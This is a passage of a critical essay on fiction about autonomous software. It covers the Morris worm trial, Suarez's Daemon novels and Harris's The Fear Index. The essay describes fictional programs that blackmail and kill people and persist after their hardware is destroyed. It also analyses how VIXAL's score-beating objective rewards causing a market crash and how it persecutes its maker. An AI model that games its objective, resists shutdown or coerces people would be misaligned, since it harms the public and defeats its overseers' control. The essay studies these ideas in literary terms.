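Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which GAO had described as untried in cases of this kind. McIlroy remembers that the trial judge was incredulous about the felony charge and wouldn't proceed until the prosecutor's superiors in Washington confirmed it. A jury convicted Morris in January 1990. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine, with no prison time.

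The law punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby damages information or prevents its authorized use, causing losses of at least $1,000. On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to both the access and the harm, so the government had to prove he intended both. The government replied that the word applied only to the access.

Some of the legislative history supported Morris. A House committee had described the new crime as "malicious damage", and a Senate report referred to people who intentionally alter, damage or destroy data. The government pointed to a comma that separated the access from the damage. The judges didn't think a comma could settle the matter, so they compared the 1986 law with the 1984 version it had replaced. Congress had originally written "knowingly" twice, before the access and before the damage, but in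 1986 it wrote "intentionally" only before the access. The court concluded that prosecutors had to prove intent to gain unauthorized access but not intent to cause damage.

Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his authority, because he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this too. He had used the email and lookup programs to get into other machines, which was not their purpose, and the worm guessed passwords on computers where he had no account.

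Other defendants later made the same argument about damage. Kerr, in the *New York University Law Review*, cites *United States v. Sablan* (1996), in which another appeals court rejected it. Congress has since rewritten the provision. The version in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* makes it a separate offence to knowingly send out a program and intentionally cause damage.

### Responsible for more than he intended

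In Brunner's novel, Fluckner and Haflinger intend both the break-in and what follows, so each would be guilty under either reading of the 1986 law.

Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers and stay there unnoticed. He did not intend the crashes, which exposed it within hours. The court still held him responsible for everything the worm did. The law did not require the court to decide whether he was a vandal or a careless researcher. A reader of thrillers might feel cheated by a verdict that leaves out the motive.

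Like Morris, Shoch and Hupp at Xerox released a program that got out of control and crashed computers they had never meant to harm. The 1986 law did not exist yet, but they would probably have had little to fear from it because, unlike Morris, they ran their worms on Altos whose users had agreed to the arrangement.

This way of assigning responsibility depends on there having been a trespass, so it doesn't help when every program has permission to be where it is, as trading programs do on a stock exchange, and the harm comes from their combined actions.

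## The dead programmer's plan in Daemon and Freedom™

Matthew Sobol, the programmer in Daniel Suarez's *Daemon*, can't be put on trial as Morris was for his worm, because Sobol's program starts killing people only after he is dead. The novel opens with a Reuters report that Sobol, the 34-year-old chief technology officer of the games company CyberStorm, has died of brain cancer. In the next scene, which BingeBooks reprints, Joseph Pavlos, a programmer with a gift for logic, is lying in the dirt with a deep cut in his throat. As he bleeds, he remembers the news and "Sobol's game finally made sense," so readers learn who is responsible before a detective appears.

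### A consultant's worry

Suarez designed database systems for companies. He told Time that the book began when he noticed that an algorithm he was working on directed what a thousand people did. He thought that bots, small automated programs, could do a great deal before anybody noticed if someone put them in the right places. The more systems he connected, the more this troubled him. He considered writing a white paper, decided that nobody would read it, and wrote a thriller instead.

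Suarez worried that companies, without meaning any harm, were making the whole economy easier to break by connecting everything to everything else for efficiency. He said that if his books have a theme, it is unintended consequences, yet Sobol intends nearly everything the Daemon does in the first novel. Benford had also replaced an accident with a deliberate scheme when he turned the faulty code at Livermore into a swindle. In *Daemon*, nobody planned the fragile economy, but Sobol sees how to exploit it.

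Suarez began writing in 2002 and had 1,135 pages by early 2004. He doubted that he could sell a self-published novel of that length, so he split it in two. Literary agents weren't interested in the first half and told him it was "too technical", as he recalls in *Carsten Kuhr Interviews Daniel Suarez* (2015). He published it himself in 2006, with his name spelled backwards on the cover, and he and his wife promoted it to bloggers and technology experts. He told Publishers Weekly that he chose "Leinad Zeraus" because the web was full of other Daniel Suarezes, whereas the reversed name gave him the first ten pages of search results. He told Time that he hadn't wanted clients to know he was writing about hacking while he worked on their networks. Publishers approached him after an article in *Wired*, and Dutton's edition became a bestseller in 2009.

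Suarez spent months travelling around the Midwest for the sequel in 2008, just after the economic collapse. By then some of the events he had invented, including bank failures, had happened, so he pushed the story further ahead.

The split affected how readers understood the story. Suarez had planned one book in which they would first see the Daemon as "a horrible, scary villain" and then begin to doubt that it was one. Anyone who bought *Daemon* in 2006 had to wait more than three years for the part that raised those doubts.

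### A logic tree with three goals

Suarez told Frank Rieger, in the interview on P2P Foundation's page, that the Daemon is at heart a "logic tree". A logic tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads to an action or to another question. A bank's telephone menu is a small logic tree, in which a caller presses 2 for a lost card, then 1 if someone has used it. The Daemon's tree works the same way, but it is vast and its branches sit on many computers. Suarez gave the Daemon three goals at the start: to infect companies' networks, to find human followers using consumer data and social networks, and to manage those followers so that they complete tasks.

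Sobol's program first checks whether his obituary has appeared, then starts moving money once it has. Natalie Philips, a computer scientist at the National Security Agency, finds that tens of millions of dollars left Sobol's accounts right after his death. He had also arranged large lines of credit in his last months, and that money went abroad on the day he died. Philips suspects that thousands of copies of each component exist, and that the remaining copies can rebuild the program if investigators destroy the rest. Haflinger's final worm survives in much the same way, but it has no money of its own.

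The Daemon can buy goods and services, but it also needs people, and it finds many of them through Sobol's online games. Scripts hidden in the games select players by skill and personality. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, Sobol hides messages in the games by building them from pieces of scenery that each appear in thousands of other places. The pieces line up only for a player standing in the right spot, so an investigator who examines the files one by one finds nothing. The program can't recognize intelligence in conversation, but it can treat reaching the message as passing a test.

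Brian Gragg, an identity thief who later calls himself Loki, is one such player. When he first appears, he arranges the rape of a teenage girl so he can sell a video of it. In a recorded message, Sobol tells him that society threw him away, but that he is intelligent and self-reliant and would make a good soldier. Charles Mosely, a drug trafficker in a private prison in Texas, gets out because the Daemon cleans up his record. When he hesitates, it warns him that it could send him back to prison as a child molester. Anderson, a journalist who has lost her job, receives a consultant's retainer from a company the Daemon probably owns, and feels secure for the first time in her life.

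Members join a private network called the darknet. They wear glasses that lay a virtual world called D-Space over the real one, so that labels float above people's heads and a glowing line can show the way to a meeting. As in a role-playing game, they complete tasks to earn credits and climb through about two hundred levels. Members at higher levels get better equipment, including driverless cars that can kill.

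### How the Daemon confirms a murder

The Daemon sets a task and offers a reward or makes a threat, then scans several public newsfeeds to check whether the task is done. Suarez told Rieger that the Daemon never understands the events it monitors. *From Parasite to Symbiont* (2025), an article in the journal *Humanities*, quotes the message that one member receives after killing someone: "Confirmed. Two thousand network credits."

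The darknet's members murder thousands of spammers around the world. Suppose that one target is a man called John Marsh. His murder might pass through the loop like this:

1. A script chooses a member who lives near Marsh and sends him the name, the address and the reward.
2. The member kills Marsh, or he doesn't.
3. Other scripts search the newsfeeds for "John Marsh" close to words such as "dead" or "murdered".
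4. If several newsfeeds match, the member receives his credits and the tree moves on to its next branch.
5. If nothing matches within a week, a script threatens the member or gives the task to someone else.

None of these steps establishes that Marsh is dead, because the scripts check only for reports of his death, which can be wrong. If a different John Marsh dies in a car crash, the member may collect his credits without doing anything. If the police keep the murder out of the papers, the scripts send a second killer after a man who is already dead. A member who would rather not kill anyone could plant a false report. The obituary has the same weakness. Newspapers occasionally publish one by mistake, and if that had happened during Sobol's illness, Pavlos would have died while the police could still arrest Sobol.

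Suarez's own plot contains a false report of this kind. The Daemon frames Pete Sebeck, the detective who investigates the first deaths, and he becomes the chief suspect. A court sentences him to death, and the public believes he has been executed. A script that searched the newsfeeds for his death would have found it reported. In the sequel he "rises from the supposed grave", in the words of the Publishers Weekly review of *Freedom™*.

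Suarez's solution is to add people. Members act as the Daemon's eyes and ears, he told Rieger, and they have a stake in its survival. Later, millions of them vote tasks up or down, and the Daemon measures its success by their votes. This is a sensible repair, although people who earn credits for good news have an incentive to misreport.

### The case against Sobol

Sobol murders Pavlos and a colleague named Singh with booby traps because they worked on the Daemon and know how parts of it fit together. Pavlos had done what Sobol, his boss, asked him to do, and according to Suarez he was one of many developers at CyberStorm who did not know what their work was for.

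The police then try to enter Sobol's mansion. Warwick notes that Jon Ross, a computer security consultant who has begun to understand the program, warns them not to, but the FBI suspects Ross and ignores him. A driverless Humvee and built-in traps defend the house. Kevin Carson, in a review on the same P2P Foundation page, puts the number of dead officers in the dozens. Roy Merritt, who leads the FBI's rescue team, catches fire and still fights his way inside. After the siege, the Daemon frames Sebeck as the mastermind. The press and most of the government then dismiss the affair as a hoax, so Sebeck goes to death row and the program keeps spreading.

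The Daemon spreads into thousands of companies, and Sobol tells their executives in a video that it now runs their computers, perhaps better than they did. He warns that it will destroy all their data if they contact the authorities, and promises that if they keep quiet they will take customers from competitors who resisted. In another message he calls parasites the most successful organisms of all time, giving the example of *Sacculina*, which castrates a crab, grows into its brain and controls its behavior.

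Sobol says that the Daemon is like fire, neither good nor evil, and will burn those who don't learn to use it. The comparison doesn't excuse Sobol, who set the Daemon running. Suarez calls him the "fictional antagonist" of the books, and Machine Vision UiB, a research database, describes the Daemon as carrying out its creator's will after his death. In the first novel, Sobol is a clear example of a programmer who intends what his software does, and the program hardly ever departs from his purpose.

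His death also makes him worse than a living blackmailer, who might lose his nerve, take a smaller sum or feel sorry for somebody. Nobody can arrest Sobol or tell him that circumstances have changed. Philips says that the Daemon answers to no one and has no fear of punishment. That is true of any program, but the person behind it usually fears prison. The recordings make it easy to forget that Sobol is dead, since he speaks as though he were in the room. In his last message to the detective, he allows that the recording may be playing to an empty room, saying, "If you're really there, Sergeant, good luck to you all."

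### Could anyone plan this far ahead?

Rieger objected that Sobol would need supernatural powers to write such software, test it and predict what everyone would do. Arithmetic supports the objection, since a plan that depends on only twenty successive yes-or-no events can unfold in more than a million ways, and Sobol had to prepare for them while he was dying. The A.V. Club's *Daniel Suarez* calls the story's central idea "patently impossible", though its reviewer thought Suarez got the rest of the technology right.

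Ross gives one explanation in the novel, that Sobol's program succeeds because "it doesn't anticipate you — it manipulates you." Executives who discover that a dead man controls their computers could respond in dozens of ways, such as hiring investigators, rebuilding the network or calling a newspaper. Sobol's video to the companies makes going to the authorities ruinous and silence profitable, and most executives keep quiet. His decision tree then needs only two branches here, one that wipes the data and one that carries on. In *Freedom™* he leaves a false back door into the Daemon, and his enemies reveal themselves by trying to use it, so he doesn't have to know in advance who they are.

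Part of Suarez's reply to Rieger was that no one writes large software alone. Sobol had a company full of programmers, and later a crowd of members who improved the system for rewards. Suarez added that the Daemon has no central core, so the failure of one part doesn't bring down the others.

Giving each step to several members makes a plan much more likely to succeed. A plan with twenty steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of working, succeeds about 36 per cent of the time if every step has to work the first time. If the Daemon gives each step to three members and needs only one of them to succeed, the chance rises above 99 per cent.

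But that calculation assumes the three members fail for unrelated reasons. If the mistake is in their instructions, all three will make it, much as each computer at Xerox that loaded the bad copy of the worm crashed in turn. The Daemon also can't repeat some steps. It has one chance to hold the mansion and one to frame Sebeck, and both come early, before it has a crowd to help. Rieger's objection therefore seems right about the first novel but much weaker against the second.

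### The scenes Suarez cut

In the same answer, Suarez admitted that a system like the Daemon would make all sorts of errors. He had written scenes in which it did, including some that left followers "marooned in a hopeless logic loop". He thought these scenes were accurate but cut them because they got in the way of the story.

A logic loop is a series of instructions that leads back to its own beginning. A member might have orders to leave a package at a railway station and wait until the newsfeeds mention it. If a cleaner throws the package away, no story appears, so the script finds no match and repeats the order. The member can't obey because he no longer has the package, and the script has no branch for his situation. Each repetition may carry a heavier threat, and he can't explain the problem to the script's author, who is dead.

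An editor would want that scene gone because thriller readers expect each event to change what happens next, and a loop changes nothing. Thrillers can keep failures that advance the plot. Gerrold kept the noisy telephone line in *When HARLIE Was One* because it leads to a plague of programs. Writers drop the errors that strand one person and have no further consequences, which are probably most of the errors that people meet in real software. Suarez is only one novelist talking about one manuscript, but writers seldom explain what they deleted, and he says outright that he gave up accuracy for momentum.

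The cuts also affect who gets the blame, because without those scenes almost every death in the first novel looks deliberate. If the Daemon made mistakes, some people would die for reasons Sobol had never considered. Readers would then have to decide how far he was responsible for harm he had made possible but hadn't chosen, which is close to the question the judges faced with Morris. Suarez had thought about such deaths, and told Rieger that a failure might be fatal to a human user without affecting "the overall organism".

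### A new enemy in Freedom™

Freedom™, the sequel, shows that Sobol used the Daemon and its killings to force the start of a society that could survive the collapse of the global economy. Millions of ordinary people have joined the darknet, and many of them live in self-sufficient communities called holons. In Greeley, Iowa, small workshops make goods from plans that customers order over the network. A nearby farmer raises cattle on prairie grass, lets chickens follow them across the fields, and powers the farm with two wind turbines. In the New Mexico desert, members are building a tower to supply energy and fresh water.

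The Daemon's opponents are corporations and their private armies. They plan to break into it and use it to keep control of a failing economy. Their commander, known only as the Major, makes Sobol look almost moderate. He tells Sebeck that people need someone to tell them what to think, and he orders his men to kill everyone they find in the darknet communities and burn every building, so that no one will remember such places existed.

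Suarez told Time that he wanted readers to ask whether a villain who won't run humanity off a cliff is good, neutral, or neither. He also warned that the book was "not a how-to manual". The plot makes it hard to keep the question open, though, because Sobol predicts that tens of millions will die if the Daemon wins and billions if it fails. Both figures are his own, and a forecast of more deaths could be used to excuse any massacre. Readers who accept the forecast tend to judge the harm leniently. TV Tropes calls the Daemon by far the least evil faction and says that it killed fewer than a dozen people at its inception, whereas Carson counts dozens at the mansion alone. Neither count includes the spammers murdered later or the dozens of financiers killed at the start of the sequel. Sobol judges himself more severely, calling what he did "reckless and irresponsible" in his final message.

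A Kirkus review quoted by BookBrowse complained that the first novel had drawn "a sharper line between good and evil". The line in *Freedom™* seems sharp enough, but it now runs between the darknet and the Major. A Libertarian Futurist Society review (2012) rejected the idea that malevolent people control much of the economy and will go to extremes to keep it. That objection recalls Suarez's original worry that consultants and managers had made the world fragile by doing their jobs well. Brunner likewise supplied culprits for his country's accidental decline.

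The society's reviewer found the people who join the network more convincing. Some assume, on thin evidence, that it shares their values. Others badly need a job or somewhere to belong, and put aside their qualms about building obviously dangerous weapons. Suarez is good at showing how such people drift in without needing a villain to command them.

### Have the members taken over?

Suarez told Rieger that by the time the Daemon had millions of followers, it was no longer what Sobol had envisioned. Members with enough power could set tasks and add branches to the logic tree. Loki makes a similar claim in a passage Giguère quotes from *Freedom™*, telling an NSA codebreaker that members don't obey the Daemon like automatons and that the darknet is "just a reflection of the people in it".

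Loki has an interest in saying so, because the darknet has turned him from a petty criminal into one of the most powerful people alive. The best evidence for his claim is what the members later do to him. As the fighting dies down, he has less to do and far too much power, and he ruins one man's credit rating for pushing into a queue. The members have created an avatar of Roy Merritt, the FBI agent who walked through fire at Sobol's mansion, and it strips Loki of his powers. Merritt spent the first novel fighting the Daemon, so Sobol could hardly have known that the members would choose him for this role.

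This is less clearly a departure from Sobol's plan. According to TV Tropes, Sobol expected trouble of this sort and designed the darknet to adapt to its members' wishes. Carson likewise writes that the society as a whole comes to matter more than the Daemon and to exist for its own purposes, but that this was "Sobol's objective all along". Sobol chose to let the members decide many things for themselves.

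The Daemon has grown beyond what Sobol knew, but it still serves his aims. In his final message, he even treats the members' success as the end of a quest he had set. To really depart from his plan, the members would have to do something he would have wanted to stop, such as voting to close the darknet and give the companies back their computers. Anyone who campaigned for that would be taking a serious risk, because by Suarez's account the system kills people who try to wreck it.

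*From Parasite to Symbiont* goes further than Carson and reads the Daemon as infrastructure that people live inside, like roads and water pipes, rather than as a villain. The comparison suits the holons, but the article overstates its case in saying that the darknet has no votes and no appeals. Members vote constantly, and the Merritt avatar can check even Loki. The article is more convincing when it warns that such a system may only rebuild old hierarchies in a less visible form. A person with a low rating in Greeley can't easily find out who wrote the rule that ranks him, though he can see who outranks him by looking above people's heads.

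Giguère offers the most ambitious reading, arguing that the Daemon is neither a person nor an ordinary computer system. He compares it to the *daimon* described by the second-century writer Apuleius, which accompanies people as they think and advises them. He also invokes the Stoics' term *hegemonikon*, the directing principle of the mind. On this view the Daemon has no self, and its purpose is to make people face the question of what they are for. That helps to explain how Loki can feel free while he does what Sobol's program rewards, since an adviser doesn't give orders. But Sobol did have a self, and Giguère quotes his recorded speech about the people who resist necessary change, in which Sobol says, "I am at war with them."

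Some readers still attribute a self to the software. In the review *Freedom*, Thomcat (2018) writes that "killer software develops a conscience" in the sequel, but leaves open whether the Daemon is true AI or clever scripting. Any conscience in *Freedom™* belongs to the members who decided that Loki had gone too far.

### Software that hires people

In early 2026 a website called RentAHuman.ai began letting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hire people for jobs in the physical world, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk (2026). The blog post *Daemon: a 2006 techno-thriller that reads like a 2026 product roadmap* compares people hired through the site to Suarez's recruits, who also carry out tasks for a program and collect a reward without seeing the larger plan.

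The likeness is in the method of hiring. But a current AI model can read a news story and judge whether the John Marsh in it is the right one, which Sobol's scripts never could. According to TWiT's *What Makes Human Intelligence Unique in the Age of AI?* (2026), Suarez said on a podcast in November 2026 that he still doubted such models understand anything. His novels don't depend on whether software can understand, since the Daemon kills people without understanding them.

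The blog post also points out that, more importantly, Sobol's intention lies behind everything the Daemon does, whereas real AI systems come from many competing companies and no one fully controls them. Suppose five hundred people each ask an agent to get them an early appointment at the same clinic, and each agent pays someone to stand in the queue. By eight in the morning the queue is so long that a woman with chest pains gives up and goes home.

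## The trading program in The Fear Index

Unlike Daniel Suarez, who began with an economy that nobody had meant to make fragile and ended with a culprit, Robert Harris started with the culprit. He told Jeff Glor of CBS News, in *"The Fear Index," by Robert Harris*, that more than twelve years earlier he had wanted to write a *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for the twenty-first century, in which a private corporation would threaten freedom instead of the state. He thought about the idea while writing other books, and decided to set it in finance after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

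In Orwell's novel the people in charge know what they are doing. O'Brien, the official who tortures the hero, tells him that the Party seeks power for its own sake. A corporate version would presumably have needed an executive like O'Brien, but *The Fear Index* has none. Alexander Hoffmann, the physicist who founded the fund, hardly knows what to do with his money. His English partner, Hugo Quarry, who looks after the clients, thinks of the profits in terms of what they will add to a yacht he has ordered.

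In the acknowledgements to *The Fear Index*, Harris thanks the hedge fund staff who let him watch them for a day and the scientist who twice showed him round the computing grid at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He also takes the blame for the book's "Gothic flights of fantasy". The book combines a well-researched story about a trading program with something close to a ghost story, and the program behaves quite differently in the two.

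### What the VIX measures

The novel's title is the nickname of the VIX, which the Chicago Board Options Exchange publishes. The VIX uses the prices of options to estimate how much the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, will move over the next thirty days. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Someone who owns a share worth $100 might pay for the right to sell it at $95 at any time in the next month, as a kind of insurance. When investors are nervous, more of them want insurance, which raises the price of options and therefore the VIX.

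In *The Fear Index and Frankenstein Finance*, published by the Society for Cultural Anthropology, the social scientist Paul Langley quotes the more technical explanation of the VIX that Hoffmann gives his clients. The VIX is the square root of the rate on a thirty-day variance swap, a contract that pays out according to how much prices vary. That rate amounts to a forecast of the variance, the average squared size of price movements. Hoffmann makes a small slip when he calls the result an annualized variance, because the square root of a variance is a standard deviation, the usual measure of volatility.

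A VIX of 20 means that traders expect volatility of 20 per cent over a year. Volatility grows with the square root of time, so the figure for one month is 20 divided by the square root of 12, or about 5.8 per cent. If price movements follow a bell curve, the index has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within 5.8 per cent of its present level in a month. When the VIX doubles to 40, that range doubles to about 11.5 per cent.

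The VIX measures how much the market is expected to move, regardless of direction. It became known as the "fear index" because people mostly insure against falls. Few people outside finance noticed it until the autumn of 2008, when, as Langley recalls, it was used to track the collapse in confidence.

### How VIXAL-4 trades on fear

Hoffmann's program, VIXAL-4, searches what people write for signs of fear, whereas the VIX, which also serves as a measure of fear, is calculated from option prices. Arch (2021), in *The global financial crisis and its aftermath*, quotes Hoffmann's aim of isolating the part of a share's price that comes from "predictable patterns of human behaviour". Hoffmann chose fear because he thinks it is the strongest emotion, and because people "always behave in such predictable ways when they're frightened".

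VIXAL scans news and websites and counts words such as "panic", "dread" and "anthrax". It compares the counts with recent price movements to learn what shares tend to do when such words become more common. When that happens again, it bets against the shares it expects to fall, and may close the bet within minutes or seconds. It also revises its own methods. Quarry says it can learn what to look for and then "teach itself what to look for next".

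VIXAL counts frightening words much as a spam filter does, and this needs no more understanding. But a spam filter's decisions don't cause people to send more spam, whereas VIXAL's trades can add to the words it counts. If it sells heavily because frightening words are spreading, its sales can lower prices, journalists will use more frightening words to report the fall, and VIXAL will count those too.

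Hoffmann and Quarry show the program to their richest clients on the morning of 6 May. Its latest trades include 12.5 million options to sell shares in Vista Airways, a budget airline, at €7.28 each. This puzzles the clients, since Vista's passenger numbers and profit forecasts are up. Then the television news shows a Vista airliner crashing at a Moscow airport. Nearly a hundred pages later, Harris explains that terrorists brought it down and that the program had found a warning on a jihadist website while the plane was still in the air.

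The 2015 essay *The politics of algorithmic finance* points out that VIXAL worked here as Hoffmann had designed it to, finding relevant information and trading on it. The essay compares this with a real incident in April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell by 143.5 points, apparently because trading programs had read the message, and recovered in less than five minutes. A program that counts words can barely distinguish that message from the true one about the plane.

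VIXAL also had no reason to warn anybody about the plane, because its objective measured only money. A clerk who came across the threat would surely have telephoned the airline.

### From hedged trades to a bet on a crash

A hedge fund is supposed to protect its bets. Suppose it expects Procter & Gamble, the household goods company, to do badly. It can short the shares, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. But if the whole market rises, Procter & Gamble will probably rise with it and the fund will lose money. So the fund also buys shares of equal value in a similar company. If the market then rises, the fund loses money on the shares it shorted but makes money on the shares it bought, so it is betting only on which company does better.

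VIXAL's departure begins around midnight, as the story opens, when the program proposes shorting another three million Procter & Gamble shares at $62, which would double its position. The duty dealer asks whether Hoffmann approves. He emails "OK" and goes to bed. The position is now $372 million. If the price drops to $55, the fund makes $42 million, and if it rises to $69, it loses the same amount.

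By morning VIXAL has made many such bets. In the demonstration scene, extracted in City A.M.'s *The Fear Index*, Hoffmann reads out a short of 1.2 million shares in Wynn Resorts and frowns, because VIXAL normally makes a complicated pattern of hedged trades. A client named Klein takes the mouse, finds more of these bets, and asks, "Is an asteroid about to hit the earth, or what?" Quarry has already told the clients that there must be some logic to the trades, or VIXAL wouldn't have made them.

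Quarry's answer is circular, though he may have no better one. Hoffmann built VIXAL to find patterns that people can't see, so a trade that puzzles everyone could be a fault or exactly what the clients are paying for. The fund has returned 83 per cent over three years, about 22 per cent a year, while markets have done badly. The Vista crash then makes the strangest trade on the screen look brilliant, so the staff find it even harder to tell a clever trade from a fault.

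The chief risk officer, Ganapathi Rajamani, objects anyway, and Quarry dismisses him. The program then abandons its hedges and bets enormous sums on a fall in the whole market. Hoffmann reflects that it may be making decisions "not entirely compatible with our interest". *The politics of algorithmic finance* takes "our" to mean humanity's, since the fund itself is rapidly getting richer. That afternoon American share prices collapse and the bets pay off.

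### Why a program might cause a fall

In *The Capitalist Algorithm*, the political economists Nitzan and Bichler (2014) attribute the change of strategy to VIXAL's objective, which they say is to "beat the average". The small example below uses invented numbers to show how this could work.

Suppose a program's score is its fund's return minus the market's return. It can make ordinary hedged trades, or it can bet the value of the whole fund on a fall in the market. It can also start a fall by selling heavily, which costs 3 per cent of the fund.

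| Strategy (illustrative figures) | Market's return | Fund's return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, and leave the market alone | +1% | +2% | +1 |
| Bet on a fall that doesn't come | +1% | −1% | −2 |
| Bet on a fall and cause it | −10% | +7% | +17 |
| Cause a fall without betting on it | −10% | −3% | +7 |

Causing the fall raises the program's score in two ways, because the fund's return goes up and the average it has to beat goes down. If the market falls by *d* per cent, the bet is *s* times the size of the fund and starting the fall costs *c* per cent, the score is (1 + *s*) × *d* − *c*. In the third row that is 2 × 10 − 3, or 17. In the bottom row the clients have lost money, yet the program scores far better than it did with the hedged trades that made them a profit.

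The thermostat in the first part of this history went wrong when somebody put a lamp under its sensor. A trading program large enough to move prices can change its own input in much the same way. If Hoffmann had told VIXAL only to make money, the bottom row would lose its appeal, but VIXAL would still make more by betting on a fall and causing it than by hedging.

In practice this is harder than the table suggests. To collect its profit, the program has to buy back the shares it shorted, and if nobody else is selling, its purchases will push the price up again. The trade therefore depends on other people panicking and continuing to sell, and VIXAL specializes in predicting when they will.

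The program could do all this without a concept of a crash. A program that learns from its own trading could detect that prices tend to drop after it sells in bulk, and that its score improves when they do. Nitzan and Bichler say that VIXAL has become self-aware, but its objective is enough to explain the trades as they describe them.

They also state as a fact that VIXAL triggers the crash, but Harris leaves more room for doubt. The narrator's description of the crash, which Arch quotes, has "algorithms sniffing and sniping at one another" as they search for buyers, so VIXAL is one program among many. Harris makes it plain that VIXAL bet on the fall and profited from it, but readers can at most reasonably infer that it started the fall.

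### The orders in Hoffmann's name

The ghost story begins before any of the trades look strange. Hoffmann comes home from work to find a first edition of Charles Darwin's *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals*, worth perhaps $15,000, with the dealer's slip marking the pages on fear. He collects such books and had looked at this one online, but he hadn't ordered it. A little before four in the morning, he hears a noise and goes downstairs, where he finds the burglar alarm off and a pair of black boots beside the front door. The intruder, Karp, knocks him out.

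During the day, someone buys every piece in the first exhibition by Hoffmann's wife, Gabrielle, which humiliates her. Hoffmann learns that there are hidden cameras in his home and office and that he owns a warehouse full of computers. All the evidence points to Hoffmann himself. The bookseller has an email from him, the cameras were installed on his instructions, and his name is on the warehouse deeds.

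Harris reports VIXAL's trades directly but only implies that it is behind the persecution of Hoffmann. The trades appear on a screen in front of witnesses, and after the crash a member of staff announces that VIXAL is still trading. The evidence for the persecution is a collection of documents that Hoffmann can't remember writing, and Hoffmann himself concludes that the program wrote them. His head wound and an earlier breakdown at CERN make him a less than ideal witness, though Harris clearly means us to accept his conclusion. Harris treats the death of Rajamani, who falls down a lift shaft after threatening to report the fund's illegal activities, the same way.

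Inspector Leclerc of the Geneva police follows the documents and comes to suspect Hoffmann. This is sensible police work. An order in a man's name, from his account, for something he is known to like, would normally show that he had placed it. In Suarez's *Daemon* the search for a person whose purpose the software carries out leads correctly to Sobol. Here the same search leads to an innocent man, or at least to one who is innocent of ordering the book. (Hoffmann does kill Karp, in a struggle in a hotel room, and then makes the death look like suicide.)

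VIXAL may frighten Hoffmann, its maker, because doing so serves its objective. A program that profits by predicting frightened people would gain from having one to study, and the cameras would let it watch his fear develop. A review in the Catholic magazine Commonweal suggests instead that VIXAL disposes of people who get in its way. That fits Rajamani but not the start of the story, because Hoffmann isn't in the way when the Darwin book arrives, and a couple of hours later he approves the big Procter & Gamble trade without a question.

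VIXAL's games with Hoffmann take far more than counting the word "panic". In a 2012 review for The Complete Review, M. A. Orthofer objected that they would need cognitive abilities far beyond any program of the time. Part of this objection is dated, since an AI agent can now order a book for its user. But VIXAL also gets a stranger past an alarm and picks purchases that will hurt Hoffmann's marriage. Whatever explains its trades, it is hard to imagine anything doing all this without some understanding of people.

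### How Harris uses the word "alive"

Late in the book, Hoffmann buys 100 litres of petrol and burns down the warehouse. In a passage Arch quotes, Lin Ju-Long then tells Quarry that VIXAL is still trading. When Quarry says he has just seen the hardware burn, Lin replies that it must have other hardware they don't know about. Lin goes on to call this "quite miraculous", though his first explanation is enough to account for it. Haflinger's worm and the Xerox worms also kept running when someone destroyed a part, because there were copies elsewhere.

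After watching a warehouse burn, Quarry pictures VIXAL as a "glowing celestial digital cloud" that might be in an office block in Mumbai or on a hundred thousand home computers. He doesn't actually know where the program is.

The word "alive" appears in the last chapter, in a company slogan in capital letters. According to its first three lines, the company of the future will have no workers and no managers and will be "a digital entity". The fourth line is "THE COMPANY OF THE FUTURE WILL BE ALIVE". The sentence is about a company and is in the future tense, though a reader can easily take it as VIXAL introducing itself. Businesses have long described themselves as living things, and a program that reads millions of pages of text could produce such a line without feeling anything.

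Elsewhere, Harris more bluntly describes VIXAL as "purely mechanical", without "emotion or conscience", and with no purpose except to survive by accumulating money. Nitzan and Bichler quote another line, in which he writes that one could no more judge it morally than one could judge a shark, because it was "simply behaving like a hedge fund".

Comparing VIXAL to a shark excuses it from blame, since nobody holds a shark responsible, but doesn't show that it has no mind. A person can lack a conscience and still be conscious, and a shark very probably has experiences of some kind. The comparison also fits poorly with "purely mechanical", because it presents VIXAL as an animal as well as a machine. Crosthwaite (2013), in *Animality and Ideology in Contemporary Economic Discourse*, describes a similar change in *Homo economicus*, the self-interested person of economic theory, whom economists long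 treated as a machine and have recently begun to imagine as an animal. A British government report that came out just before the novel used similar language, referring to "aggressive predatory algorithms".

In an NPR interview, carried by WUSF as *Robert Harris, In 'Fear' Of A Financial Frankenstein*, Harris said of the millions of linked computers behind real markets, "It's not alive in any recognizable sense." But he added that the network determines our existence and is slightly outside human control. Because he was talking about real markets, the remark doesn't establish what VIXAL is, but it is consistent with the "purely mechanical" description.

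The closing pages do not seem to require readers to believe that VIXAL is conscious. They offer only the program's persistence, a slogan and what Quarry imagines. Whether VIXAL understands anything is harder to say. It needs no understanding to trade, so half the novel is about mindless software in the full sense, but it torments Hoffmann with so much knowledge of him that it is hard to call mindless there.

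### Hoffmann, the program and capital

Harris's epigraph, a warning from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* about the danger of acquiring knowledge, points the reader towards Hoffmann. Shelley began her novel beside Lake Geneva in Lord Byron's company, and Tonkin (2011) notes in *Robert Harris* that several names in *The Fear Index* allude to their circle. Hoffmann's house, the Villa Clairmont, shares its name with Shelley's stepsister, Claire Clairmont. Hoffmann, who has no children, looks round the humming warehouse and feels something like a parent seeing a child out in the world for the first time.

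Morris could at least say that he had never seen his worm spread before, but Hoffmann does not have that excuse. At CERN he built an earlier learning program that began to spread into the laboratory's computers, and CERN dismissed him when he refused to restrain it. He then gave the next version ten billion dollars to trade with.

Hoffmann did not want the crash or the persecution, whereas Sobol intended what his program did. Frankenstein's creature is also a poor model for VIXAL. The creature explains at length that its maker abandoned it, and it kills people he loves in revenge. VIXAL has no such grievance, so reviewers who call the book a Frankenstein story are rather misleading about the program, though the comparison does fit Hoffmann.

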